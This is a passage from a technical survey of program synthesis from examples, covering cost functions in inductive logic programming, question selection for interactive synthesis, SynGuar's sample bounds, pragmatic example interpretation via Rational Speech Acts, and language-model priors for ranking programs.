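The MDL score used by Hocquette and colleagues has the same weakness as Cigol, because when all the examples are positive, the hypothesis that everything is true makes no errors and has a single literal. *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) replaces this score with the length in bits of a message that encodes a hypothesis and then the examples. Specifying which examples occurred takes more bits when the hypothesis covers many other instances, so overly general rules make the message longer. Muggleton published a Bayesian method for learning from positive examples in 1996, but Sharma and colleagues note that it works only without noise and uses a prior based only on size.

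In one worked example, the numbers 2 and 5 are positive examples and 3 is a negative one. Stating the hypothesis that all primes are positive, including its estimated error rates, takes 12.1 bits, and the examples take another 5.4, for a total of 17.5. Naming three of the ten possible numbers and labelling each takes only 9.9 bits, so the rule saves nothing with so few examples.

Sharma and colleagues scored 10,000 random programs per task with both cost functions and compared the test accuracy of the best program under each. They found no significant difference on 30 standard tasks, with or without added noise. Message length did better in all 12 comparisons with different proportions of positive and negative examples, significantly in 11. With a single training example, it improved accuracy by 6.8 percentage points on average. A program that memorizes the positive examples covers nothing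 else, so the penalty for generality does not discourage it, and only the length of the list counts against it.

Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, tested seven cost functions on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains. Three are based only on errors. One of these minimizes total errors, another minimizes false negatives first, and the third minimizes false positives first. Three more add size as a tie-breaker, and the last is the MDL cost. They ran Popper without a time limit until it found a hypothesis with the lowest possible cost, so differences in accuracy reflect the cost functions and not a search that stopped early.

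No cost function was best in every domain. Minimizing total errors and minimizing description length (MDL) did best overall, although MDL performed poorly when there were few positive examples. Using size to break ties improved accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others. Hocquette and Cropper also cite Murphy and Pazzani's 1993 finding that decision trees slightly larger than the smallest consistent one often predict better, which qualifies Esmeir and Markovitch's evidence for small trees.

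## When should a synthesizer ask for another example?

Cost functions and rankings are used to choose among the programs that fit a fixed set of examples. If the user is still available, a synthesizer can instead ask for the correct output on one more input and discard every program that gives a different output. It has to decide which input to ask about and when to stop asking.

### Distinguishing inputs

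Asking for another example is useful only if the remaining programs disagree on its input. Suppose that in the year task, "take the last number" and "take the first number after a comma" are both still in the version space. Both return 1998 for "In press, 1998", so asking about this row would not help the synthesizer choose between them. The row "1992 (1-27)" is a distinguishing input, an input on which two consistent programs disagree.

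*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) describes a synthesizer that assembles loop-free programs from a set of components. It uses a constraint solver to find two programs that fit all the examples so far, together with an input on which they differ. An oracle supplies the correct output for that input, and the synthesizer repeats the search with the new example added. If no two programs that fit the examples differ on any input, they all compute the same function, and the synthesizer needs no more examples.

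This oracle only has to give the output for one input, which is easier than checking a whole program against a specification, as the oracle in a counterexample loop must do. Jha and colleagues applied the method to malware written to be deliberately hard to read. The malware itself can serve as the oracle, because an analyst can run it on any input.

### Splitting the version space

Some distinguishing inputs remove far more programs than others. Suppose a language has 1,000 programs, which test whether *x* is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 1,000. The input 1 distinguishes "at least 1" from "at least 2", but if the answer is "no", it removes only one program. A synthesizer that keeps choosing such inputs may need 999 questions. The input 500 removes half the programs whatever the answer, and ten questions chosen this way always leave a single program.

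If some programs are more probable than others, the synthesizer should split the probability evenly, not the number of programs. If "at least 1" had a probability of one half, the input 1 would be the best first question. The minimax rule chooses the input *x* that minimizes

max over *y* of P(the target returns *y* on *x*),

which is the probability that remains after the least helpful answer.

Computing this for 10^20 programs is impractical. In *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2020) therefore introduce SampleSy, which draws a random sample of programs from the compressed version space and chooses the question that splits the sample best. A variant, EpsSy, asks fewer questions but has a small, bounded probability of returning a wrong program. They report that both methods were effective.

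Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, choose the input whose output has the highest entropy, the measure EUSolver uses to choose conditions. When each question has two possible answers, this rule makes the same choice as the minimax rule, but with more answers the two can differ. Suppose one question has two equally probable answers, and another has one answer with probability 0.55 and nine with probability 0.05 each. The minimax rule selects the first question because its most likely answer has a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.55 for the second. The entropy rule selects the second because it yields 2.4 bits on average, compared with 1 for the first.

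Both rules are greedy, since they look only one question ahead. Tiwari and colleagues prove that finding the best questions is hard in general. A theorem that Dasgupta published in 2004 implies that, with a finite set of programs, the entropy rule needs on average at most 4 ln(1/*p*) times as many questions as the best possible plan, where *p* is the probability of the least probable program. For 1,000 equally probable programs this factor is about 28, so the guarantee is weak.

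Using probabilities to choose questions doesn't always help. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of choosing questions when synthesizing programs that contain neural networks. Picking the question that would leave the fewest programs after the worst possible answer gave the best balance between the number of questions and computing time. It did better than picking questions at random and, to the researchers' surprise, better than weighting the answers by their predicted probabilities.

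Instead of asking for an output, a synthesizer can ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the program should use a particular input (*Interactive Program Synthesis*, 2017). In the year task, a "yes" would rule out the constant "1993" without another example, but it would not rule out a lookup table, which reads the input to find the right entry. One of the paper's scoring rules uses the ranking function to give higher scores to questions for which every possible answer leaves a highly ranked program.

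### Showing users the alternatives

Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015), in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, tested two ways of involving the user. Their tool, FlashProg, extracts data from text files, spreadsheets and web pages. The user highlights a few pieces of text, and FlashProg predicts the rest and highlights it.

The first method, program navigation, describes the top-ranked program in English and lists up to five alternatives for each part. For example, the user can replace "ending at the first occurrence of end of Camel Case" and immediately see how the highlighting changes. Because programs in the version space share parts, a few short lists cover a vast number of programs.

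The other method, conversational clarification, asks the user about outputs. FlashProg makes ten alternatives to the top-ranked program by replacing parts of it, runs them on the user's file, and looks for the first place where an alternative's output differs from that of the top-ranked program. In a task that extracts authors from a bibliography, it asks whether to highlight "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". The user's choice becomes a new example. FlashProg asks only about text that the user wants to process, whereas the synthesizer of Jha and colleagues may generate an input that would never occur.

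The study had 29 participants, with programming experience ranging from none to almost 20 years. They extracted data from three files chosen for their ambiguities, using either a basic interface or the same interface with one of the two methods added. The researchers checked 31 values that they expected people to get wrong. Both methods significantly reduced errors without changing how long the tasks took, so the questions apparently saved about as much time as they took to answer.

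Participants slightly preferred the questions when asked about their confidence in the result. This surprised Mayer and colleagues, because users of an earlier tool had asked to see its programs. They suggest that a question draws attention to a possible mistake, while a list of alternatives helps only someone who has already noticed one. No field in the study needed more than five rounds of questions. But if the ten rival programs are all wrong in the same way, the correct output is not among the choices.

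### Counting the programs that remain

If the target might lie outside the language, none of these methods limits the error of the remaining program. *SynGuar*, by Wang, Baluta and colleagues, limits this error using random examples and the finite-class bound from learning theory. The bound can require an enormous number of examples when applied to a whole language, so SynGuar uses the first few examples to shrink the version space, counts the programs that remain, and applies the bound to that number.

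In the paper's main example, a program must find the first four words of a string and put commas between them, turning "0E-E 2 u7kuZ85" into "0E,E,2,u7kuZ85". After two examples, the synthesizer takes the first two characters as the first word because this happens to fit both. The table shows how many programs remain and how many more random examples the bound requires for an error of at most 5% with 98% confidence. The first and last requirements come from the paper, and the others follow from the same formula.

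| Examples seen | Programs that fit | Further examples required | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^42 | 2,018 | 2,019 |
| 2 | about 10^20 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 4 | 304,128 | 331 | 335 |
| 6 | 864 | 214 | 220 |
| 8 | 144 | 178 | 186 |
| 11 | 36 | 150 | 161 |
| 12 | 18 | 137 | 149 |

After twelve examples, the requirement is

(1/0.05) × (ln 18 + ln 50) = 136.05,

which rounds up to 137.

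The 137 examples must be new, because the 18 remaining programs are the ones that fit the first twelve. Reusing those twelve would create the same problem as designing a language after looking at the data.

SynGuar also needs a rule for when to stop shrinking the version space. After each example it calculates

(1/*ε*) × (ln |*H*| − ln(1/*δ*)),

where |*H*| is the number of programs left, *ε* the permitted error and *δ* the permitted probability of failure. This is the largest number of further examples it will spend on shrinking, and a negative result counts as zero. With 144 programs left the limit is 21, and with 36 it is zero. SynGuar draws one more example after the limit reaches zero, which is why it stops at twelve. Wang and colleagues prove that this rule never uses more than twice as many examples as the best rule of its kind.

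Counting the programs is easy when a synthesizer stores them in a version-space algebra, but the researchers had to design a new counting procedure for a solver that joins terms with conditionals. The solver looks first for programs without conditionals, then for programs with one, then two. In one task, 213 examples were enough to accept a program without conditionals. Accepting a program with one conditional would have taken about 1,300 examples, and accepting one with two would have taken about 2,400, because those sets of programs are larger.

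Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of synthesizer with and without SynGuar. They ran each task 32 times on PROSE and 3 times on the solver with conditionals, and counted it as solved only if every run produced a program equivalent to the target.

| Synthesizer | Examples per task | Tasks solved | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 4, random | 0 of 16 | 34% |
| PROSE with SynGuar | 197 on average | 14 of 16 | 94% |
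| Solver with conditionals | 2 to 10, from the benchmark | 36 of 59 | – |
| Solver with conditionals | 4, random | 33 of 59 | 68% |
| Solver with conditionals and SynGuar | 357 on average | 53 of 59 | 90% |

The zero overstates how badly those runs did, since about a third of them were correct. The improvement presumably comes from having many more examples, and the same synthesizers might do as well with 200 or 400 examples and no theory. SynGuar's contribution is to calculate how many are enough. Of the original 100 tasks, the 59 used were those for which the researchers could write a small enough target program by hand. The inputs were random or randomly altered strings, so the 5% limit applies to such strings and not necessarily to names or addresses in a spreadsheet.

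### Random examples and chosen ones

If the target is among the 18 remaining programs, five questions that each halve the number of programs are enough to find it. SynGuar requires 137 examples because it does not assume that the target is in the language. Even if only one program remained, the formula would require 79 more examples, because that program might still be wrong.

In the language of 1,000 thresholds, chosen questions can lead to a wrong program. Suppose the target is true from 500 upwards but false from 700 to 799, which no program in the language can express. The synthesizer asks about 500 and gets the answer "true". Every later question is about a number below 500, and every answer is "false". After ten questions, only "at least 500" remains, so no distinguishing input exists. This program fits every answer, but it is wrong on 10% of the inputs from 1 to 1,000.

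Random examples would almost certainly expose this mistake. The probability that 79 of them all miss the numbers from 700 to 799 is 0.9^79, or about 0.02%. This calculation doesn't apply to the chosen questions, because the synthesizer selects them to separate its own candidates, which all give the same wrong answer for 750. A guarantee for chosen questions therefore requires an assumption about the target, such as that it is in the language or has a known prior probability.

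### Asking about Python programs

In a general-purpose language, the target is always in the version space, but so are infinitely many other programs. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell use a language model to supply the prior. They prompt the model with the starting examples and set each Python program's prior to the probability that the model writes it. After each answer from the oracle, they update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

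Their method combines random inputs with chosen questions. It draws *N* random inputs without asking for their outputs, and treats programs as equivalent if they agree on all *N*. At each round it asks about the input whose answer has the highest entropy. It stops when one group of equivalent programs has more than half of the total probability. If the program it returns, *p*, agrees with the target on all *N* inputs, then with probability at least 1−*δ*

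error ≤ (ln(1/P(*p*)) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*.

This is the bound for a program of *ℓ* bits, with the prior probability in place of 2^(−*ℓ*). The advantage is that the oracle labels only the inputs the synthesizer queries. With the 64 inputs used in the experiments, the bound is still loose. For a program with a prior probability of one in a thousand, it limits the error rate to 17% at 98% confidence.

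The number of questions depends on how probable the target was at the start. Suppose the target's group has a prior probability *q* of at most one half, and even the most probable answer to each question provides at least *γ* bits. The method then stops after at most

(1/*γ*) × log₂(1/(2*q*)) + 1

questions. For *q* = 0.01 and *γ* = 1, that is six. It returns a wrong program exactly when some group with a higher prior probability than the target's survives every question.

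Chan and Cotterell tested the method on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions of 2 to 74 lines. The synthesizer starts with one or ten examples and can request more, up to a total of 30. In the benchmark's standard approach, a language model agent chooses its own questions and decides when to stop. The agent may submit two programs for checking, while the new method submits one. The table shows the share of functions recovered from one starting example.

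| Model | Agent | Prior only, no questions | Random questions | Highest-entropy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.4% | 14.6% | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.9% | 16.8% | 21.3% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.0% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 33.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.3% | 15.9% | 24.3% | 24.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 23.9% | 13.6% | 15.6% | 17.1% |

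The method's largest accuracy gain over the agent was 22 percentage points, for Olmo 3 with ten starting examples. The number of examples needed fell most for Qwen2.5 7B with one starting example, from an average of 19.5 to 9.0. With Ministral, the method was less accurate than the agent with either one or ten starting examples. With ten starting examples, the method also needed slightly more examples than the agent for Ministral and Qwen2.5 32B.

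Choosing questions by entropy, rather than at random from the same 64 inputs, changed accuracy by no more than about two points for any model and saved only 0.3 to 1.2 examples per function. A version of the minimax rule, tested on three models, needed 0.5 to 0.9 more examples than the entropy rule, with no significant difference in accuracy.

Most failures had causes that were present before the first question. The method samples 64 programs from the language model, and in 13% to 49% of runs, depending on the model, it found no program that fitted the oracle's answers. These runs appear to be counted as using all 30 examples, which would explain the high averages, because runs that returned a program used only 2.3 to 2.7 examples. In another 34% to 63% of runs, the method returned a wrong program. The language models were overconfident: their most probable group of programs was correct much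 less often than its probability implied. A wrong group could therefore exceed 50% probability after one or two questions.

Sampling more programs raised accuracy, which was still rising at 256 programs. All six models are small by current standards, and a stronger one would probably propose the right program more often. Accuracy also depends on the 64 inputs, which a language model wrote after seeing all ten of the benchmark's starting examples, even when the synthesizer saw only one. When the researchers generated the inputs from that one example alone, accuracy fell from 34% to 28% for Qwen2.5 32B and by at most two percentage points for the other models.

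### When asking does not help

A synthesizer cannot find the target program if its language cannot express it, however many questions the user answers. For example, the language behind FlashProg's text extraction cannot express arbitrary combinations of "and" and "or", so FlashProg fails on tasks that need them. At best, the version space becomes empty and the synthesizer reports failure, as SynGuar does. In the threshold example, the synthesizer returns a wrong program instead.

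A wrong answer from the user can do similar damage, because it permanently removes the target program from the version space. A user who gets 5% of answers wrong has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten answers. Chan and Cotterell assume that the oracle is always right and leave noisy users to future work. A synthesizer could penalize contradicted programs instead of removing them, much as Handa and Rinard's does for damaged examples, but it would need more answers to reach the same confidence.

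Which method is practical depends on how much work it takes to answer the synthesizer's questions. Running an existing program on 197 random strings takes almost no effort, but few people would type 197 outputs by hand to avoid writing a short script. For a spreadsheet, the synthesizer can ask only about rows where the remaining programs disagree, and stop when there are none. Sometimes nobody can answer, for example because the examples are old records or the person who wrote them has left. The synthesizer can still find an input that distinguishes the remaining programs and warn that its output is uncertain, but it has to choose a program using only the examples it already has.

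## What does it tell a synthesizer that a person chose these examples?

Even when nobody can answer more questions, the examples may contain evidence that the synthesizer has not used, because a person chose them. Suppose someone describes a line segment in a row of four cells by marking the second and third cells as filled. Four segments cover both cells, but most people would guess the one that covers only those two, since someone who meant a longer segment would probably have marked its ends.

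Pu, Ellis and colleagues built this kind of inference into a synthesizer in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020). The synthesizer uses the factor P(*X* | *p*) in Bayes' rule, which is the probability of the chosen inputs given the program. Most of the methods described so far treat this factor as equal for all programs.

### The calculation on four regular expressions

The calculation comes from Rational Speech Acts (RSA), a model of conversation that Frank and Goodman published in 2012. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with regular expressions, which are patterns that match some strings and not others. A + means "one or more", a * means "any number, including none", and a number in braces is an exact count. For example, `0+1{1}` matches one or more 0s followed by a single 1.

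The user wants one of four expressions and gives one string that matches it. The first step is to define a synthesizer called the literal listener, which treats every expression that matches the string as equally probable.

| String | `0{1}` | `0+1{1}` | `0{2}1+` | `0+1*` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | – | – | 1/2 |
| 00 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 01 | – | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| 001 | – | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

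Given "01", the literal listener has no preference between `0+1{1}` and `0+1*`.

The second step models the user as a speaker who tends to pick strings that would lead the literal listener to the right expression. Dividing each column by its total gives the probability that the user picks each string for that expression. For `0+1{1}`, the total is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, so "01" has a probability of 0.60.

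| String | `0{1}` | `0+1{1}` | `0{2}1+` | `0+1*` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | 0.21 |
| 00 | – | – | – | 0.43 |
| 01 | – | 0.60 | – | 0.21 |
| 001 | – | 0.40 | 1 | 0.14 |

The last step is the pragmatic listener, a synthesizer that applies Bayes' rule to this speaker. If all four expressions are equally probable beforehand, the probability of `0+1{1}` given "01" is

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.21) = 0.74,

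which leaves 0.26 for `0+1*`. A user who wanted `0+1*` could have typed "00", which matches nothing else.

A speaker who gives several examples picks them one at a time, taking account of the programs that earlier examples have ruled out. In the line-segment task, a speaker who wants the two-cell segment marks the second cell with probability 0.25 and then the third with probability 0.3, which multiply to 0.075. The product is lower for each of the other three segments. The pragmatic listener therefore favors the two-cell segment only slightly, giving it a probability of 31%, against 28%, 21% and 19% for the others.

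### When the choice counts against a memorizing program

The year-extraction task shows how this reasoning can penalize a memorizing program. Suppose the user picks one of the three rows in the earlier table as an example, and the candidates are the four programs listed there plus the intended one. All five fit the example in the top row, so the literal listener gives each 20%. But a user who wanted the constant "1993" could have typed it next to either of the other rows, where no other candidate produces it. Under the RSA calculation, the constant falls to 14% and the intended program rises to 29%. The intended program gains because it shares its output with another candidate on every row, so no row would have singled it out. These numbers depend on the choice of rows and candidates.

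For regular expressions, the same calculation can favor the memorizing program. Suppose the language also has an expression that matches only "01". A speaker who wants that expression has no other matching string to give, so they pick "01" with certainty. The pragmatic listener now assigns a probability of 60% to this expression, 30% to `0+1{1}` and 9% to `0+1*`.

A lookup table can gain in the same way. Someone who wants a table of 50 country codes and nothing else would list its 50 entries, so the speaker model predicts a list of entries for that table. If the user wanted a general rule and stopped after a few rows, the table is the wrong program. The last step can include a prior that favors short programs, which would count against a long table.

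The choice of example also doesn't help distinguish two programs if the users who want them would choose the same example. In the earlier date task, a user who wants padded days and one who wants unpadded days give the same example. Either would have been clearer by choosing "3/4/2010", so not choosing it counts equally against both programs, and the calculation leaves them tied.

### Two user studies

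Pu and Ellis's team tested the idea on patterns of chickens, pigs and pebbles on a 7 × 7 grid. Their language can produce 17,976 patterns, and each example shows the symbol in one square. They recruited 55 people online and kept the data from the 48 who passed a quiz on the instructions. Each participant placed symbols one at a time to get two "robots", one literal and one pragmatic, to reproduce ten patterns. After each symbol, the robot displayed its best guess.

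Participants needed 2.8 fewer symbols per pattern with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one (95% confidence interval 2.35 to 3.22), and 77% found the pragmatic robot easier to work with. Some said they had to surround the pattern with pebbles to show the literal robot where it ended, whereas two opposite corners were enough for the pragmatic one.

The literal robot is a weak baseline because it has no preference among the patterns that fit, so the study also compared the pragmatic listener with a hand-made prior that favors patterns with few animals. In simulations, the pragmatic listener needed 3.34 symbols on average, compared with 3.8 for the prior. This comparison is still biased toward the pragmatic listener, because the simulated user was the same speaker model that the listener assumes.

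In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023) ran a similar study with 350 regular expressions over the digits 0 and 1. Half of their 30 participants could give only matching strings, while the other half could also give strings that should not match. Each participant tried to communicate four expressions to both synthesizers.

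| Strings allowed | Pragmatic synthesizer | Literal synthesizer |
|---|---|---|
| Matching only | 57 of 60 tasks solved | 29 of 60 |
| Matching and non-matching | 59 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

Participants needed a median of two examples per task with the pragmatic synthesizer and five with the literal one. In 23% of tasks, participants who could give the literal synthesizer only matching strings ran out of them without succeeding. An expression such as `0{2}` matches only "00", but more general expressions match that string too. The pragmatic synthesizer's preference for specific expressions helps in these cases.

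Non-matching strings removed nearly all of the literal synthesizer's disadvantage in solving tasks, but participants found them harder to think of. The literal synthesizer chose at random among the expressions that fit. Vaithilingam and colleagues could not have it choose the shortest one instead, because `[01]*` matches every string and would always have been chosen.

### Replacing the calculation with a ranking

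The full RSA calculation is slow because, done directly, its running time grows with the square of the number of programs times the number of possible examples, which is about 10^11 for the grid patterns.

One way to reduce the computation is to split a program into separate choices, such as the left edge, the right edge and the color, and reason about each independently. Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu (2022), in *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications*, found that this works about as well as the full pragmatic listener when a simulated speaker picks informative examples, but worse on examples recorded from people. The researchers suspect this is because those people had adapted to the full listener as they went along.

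The 2024 paper by Pu and Vaduguru's team replaces the calculation with a single ranking of all programs. For one example, the replacement is exact. The literal listener gives the same probability to every expression that matches a string, so the pragmatic listener's preferences depend only on the column totals of the first table. Dividing 1 by each total gives these scores:

- `0{2}1+`: 3
- `0{1}`: 2
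- `0+1{1}`: 1.2
- `0+1*`: 0.43

For "01", the two matching expressions score 1.2 and 0.43, and 1.2/(1.2 + 0.43) is again 0.74. So with one example, pragmatic reasoning amounts to a ranking function derived from the table of matches instead of from past tasks.

With several examples, no single ranking of programs may be right for every set, because different sets can rank the same two programs in opposite orders. The researchers therefore approximate. They simulate a speaker describing each program, record how the pragmatic listener ranks the candidates, and fit one ranking to all these records. They tried two ways of fitting it, swapping pairs of programs that are in the wrong order and training a small neural network to score programs.

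In a study with eight participants and 3,500 regular expressions, the ranking made by swapping pairs led to the right expression in 94% of tasks, compared with 66% for a literal synthesizer. The researchers also replayed the examples that people had typed in the two earlier studies. The table shows how often each synthesizer found the target program.

| Examples replayed | Literal | Full calculation | Ranking from swaps | Neural ranking |
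|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, typed for the literal synthesizer | 64% | 75% | 72% | 78% |
| Grid, typed for the pragmatic synthesizer | 15% | 92% | 50% | 87% |
| Expressions, typed for the literal synthesizer | 28% | 88% | 82% | 35% |
| Expressions, typed for the pragmatic synthesizer | 13% | 82% | 68% | 28% |

In each domain, one of the two rankings came fairly close to the full calculation and ran more than 100 times faster. But which ranking did so differed between domains, so a developer would need test data to choose between them. The literal synthesizer scored low on examples typed for the pragmatic one partly because people stopped typing as soon as the pragmatic one succeeded.

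### Neural versions

A neural network can learn from RSA calculations on small samples. In *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023) introduce PRAX, a method that starts with two networks, one that writes regular expressions from examples and one that writes examples for an expression. For each training expression, the networks propose further examples and rival expressions, and an RSA calculation on this small sample selects the most informative example. The researchers repeat this to build up a list of examples, train both networks on the results, and start another round.

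Eleven participants used three versions of the synthesizer to communicate 340 expressions in all, with up to ten examples for each. The version trained on random examples found the right expression 43% of the time, the version trained on examples that people had written for 400 expressions did so 59% of the time, and PRAX did so 66% of the time. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error, but PRAX used human examples only to choose which round's network to keep.

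In one task, a participant wanted a 4 followed by at least two As. The version trained on random examples inferred "at least one A", while PRAX inferred "at least two", presumably because someone who wanted to allow "4A" would have given it as an example.

*Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation* (Cao, Apel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to written instructions. Its method takes several programs that a language model has written for one instruction and generates alternative instructions that would suit each program. It then compares the programs in pairs to find the one that the original instruction supports most distinctively.

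### Users who are not teaching

All these calculations assume that the user picked the examples to teach the synthesizer. How much the synthesizer can infer about the expression from "01" depends on how the user came to supply it. The first row below repeats the earlier result, and the others apply Bayes' rule to users who supply examples in other ways.

| Where "01" came from | `0+1{1}` | `0+1*` |
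|---|---|---|
| The user picked it to single out the expression | 74% | 26% |
| The user picked one of the matching strings at random | 67% | 33% |
| A log contained it, and the user marked it as a match | 50% | 50% |

The second user is not teaching, but "01" is still twice as probable under `0+1{1}` as under `0+1*`, because `0+1{1}` matches only two of the four strings and `0+1*` matches all four. Muggleton's penalty for general rules in inductive logic programming relies on the same effect. Some of the pragmatic synthesizers' success with regular expressions may therefore come from users giving mostly matching strings rather than from careful teaching.

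In the last row, the expression did not influence which string appeared, so the choice of string is not evidence about the expression. The same is true of randomly generated inputs and of answers to questions the synthesizer chose. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* therefore updates its probabilities only by checking which programs fit the answers. The choice of example may also not be evidence in ordinary spreadsheets. If the user in the year task typed "1993" next to the top row only because it was at the top, the constant's probability should have stayed at 20%.

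Users who do try to teach may misjudge what the synthesizer needs. The speaker model assumes a user who knows every program in the language, but nobody using Flash Fill does. An example that rules out the alternatives a user has in mind may therefore leave many others in the version space. *Small-Step Live Programming by Example* (Ferdowsifard, Ordookhanians and colleagues, 2020) reports a "user-synthesizer gap" in a study of 13 programmers, whose idea of what the tool could do did not match its actual ability.

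Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse: assuming that people are teaching when they are not, or the reverse. Their setting is a robot that learns a person's goals from demonstrations, but the proof covers any task in which the person and the learner share the same measure of success. Write *U*(person, learner) for that success. Then

*U*(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ *U*(teaching, literal) ≥ *U*(not teaching, literal) ≥ *U*(not teaching, pragmatic).

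The first and last inequalities hold because each learner is the best possible learner for the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because teaching means giving demonstrations that help a literal learner at least as much as ordinary behavior would. So a pragmatic learner paired with a person who isn't teaching never does better than a literal learner paired with a person who is teaching.

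Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from 60 people who walked through a grid where tiles of some colors could lose them points. The experimenters told some of them that a learner would watch and that the learner's points would count towards their bonus. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner did worst with people who were not teaching. Even with people who were trying to teach, it did slightly, but not significantly, worse than the literal learner. Milli and Dragan found evidence that this happens because people differ in how much they teach. Estimating each person's tendency to teach did not solve the problem.

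The synthesis studies may have given better results because participants saw a new guess after every example and could adjust. The participants also had to communicate a given target program, which encouraged them to teach.

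## Does likelihood under a pretrained model separate general programs from test-fitting ones?

When the choice of examples gives no information about the target, a synthesizer depends again on its prior, P(*p*). Chan and Cotterell take their prior from a language model and use it to decide which questions to ask. A simpler use of such a prior is to choose the program with the highest probability under the model from several that fit the same examples.

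### From probabilities to bits

A language model treats code as a sequence of tokens, which are words, symbols or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole program is the product of these numbers, so its description length is

−log₂ P(*p*) = −Σ log₂ P(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens *t*ᵢ.

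A token with probability one half takes 1 bit, and a token with probability one in a thousand takes about 10. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can store a program in at most two bits more than the sum of its tokens' bits. The error bound for short programs therefore holds for these lengths too, as long as nobody has adjusted the model to the examples.

Ranking code by token count can give a different order from ranking it by likelihood. Suppose a common loop has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. The loop takes about 3 bits to encode. A three-digit constant that nothing in the code suggests takes about 10 bits, because each digit has a probability of about one in ten. The loop is therefore more likely under the model than the constant, even though it has more tokens.

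A long table can also be likely under a pretrained model if its contents are common knowledge. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) includes a task whose examples turn "NY", "CA" and "AK" into the names of the states. The model's program is a Python dictionary that also contains Alabama, which the examples do not mention. Suppose each of the 47 remaining states takes a tenth of a bit to encode once the list has begun. Finishing the list then adds about 5 bits. If the model gives a 1% probability to closing the list after three states, closing it there adds nearly 7 bits. Under these assumptions, the complete table is more likely than the one that memorizes the examples, although it has many times more tokens.

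The idea that code is predictable goes back to *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012), in which Hindle, Barr and colleagues found that code is more repetitive than natural language. They used n-gram models, which predict each token from the few before it. Ray and colleagues later found that such models give buggy statements lower probabilities than correct ones. Much larger models now predict code far better, but correct code can still get a low probability because it is unusual.

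### What selects the program

In programming by example, researchers have mostly used language models to propose programs and another method to choose among them. Li and Ellis sample many programs from a model, discard those that contradict the examples, and return one of the rest at random. Likelihood affects the result only because more probable programs are more likely to be sampled.

Li and Ellis (2024) found that language models were bad at inferring programs from examples without special training. To build training data, they started from a small set of hand-made problems, had a language model write similar programs and inputs, and ran the programs to get the outputs. They then trained DeepSeekCoder, an open model for code, to predict each program from its examples. At test time, they sampled many programs and returned one at random from those that fit the examples. On text-editing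 tasks, the program returned by the 33-billion-parameter version was right on every held-out input for 82% of problems, compared with 33% for Flash Fill. For 88% of problems, at least one sampled program was right. So in about a third of the failures, the model had written a correct program but a wrong one was picked. Perfect ranking, by likelihood or anything else, could have added at most 6 percentage points.

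Li and Ellis also tested whether description length predicts how many samples a problem needs. They compared the program's size, its length in bits under the distribution that generated the training problems, and its length in bits under the trained model when the prompt contains the examples. The last was the best predictor. This is close to what one would expect, since a program whose length under that model is 10 bits turns up about once in 1,000 samples. The result is about how many samples it takes to find a program that works, and it doesn't show whether the more probable of two consistent programs is more often the intended one.

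The trained model also did worse on unfamiliar problems. A smaller version solved 76% of difficult text-editing tasks when training started from problems of the same kind, and 59% when training started from an easier collection.

Zhang and Park (2025), in *PBE Meets LLM*, gave GPT-4o an example table before and after a transformation and asked for a Python function that would do the same to other tables. With one attempt, the functions filled in 79.7% of the test tables' cells correctly on average. When GPT-4o could retry after its function failed to reproduce the example, the average was 78.6% if the prompt contained the failed code and its output, and 84.6% if a separate call to GPT-4o also listed the errors. The best result, 86.3%, came from trying a conventional synthesizer first and using GPT-4o when the synthesizer failed. None of these versions used likelihood to choose a program,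 and the retries depended only on whether the program fitted the example.

One of the failures is a spurious rule that likelihood would probably not have caught. The example table had four rows, numbered 1 to 4 in the second column, and the task was to collect the last entry of each row into a single row. GPT-4o's function used the number in the second column as the position in the output. This fits the example, but it crashed on a table whose rows were numbered 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. Programs often use numbers as indices, so a language model is unlikely to give such code a low probability, whereas a separate branch for each example would be unusual.

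In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) select programs by their error on held-out data. (ERM is empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the data.) Their method, LLM-PV, shows a language model half of 200 labelled examples, and the model writes up to five programs. LLM-PV then runs the programs on the other half and returns the one with the fewest errors. The model's probabilities affect which programs it proposes but not which one LLM-PV returns.

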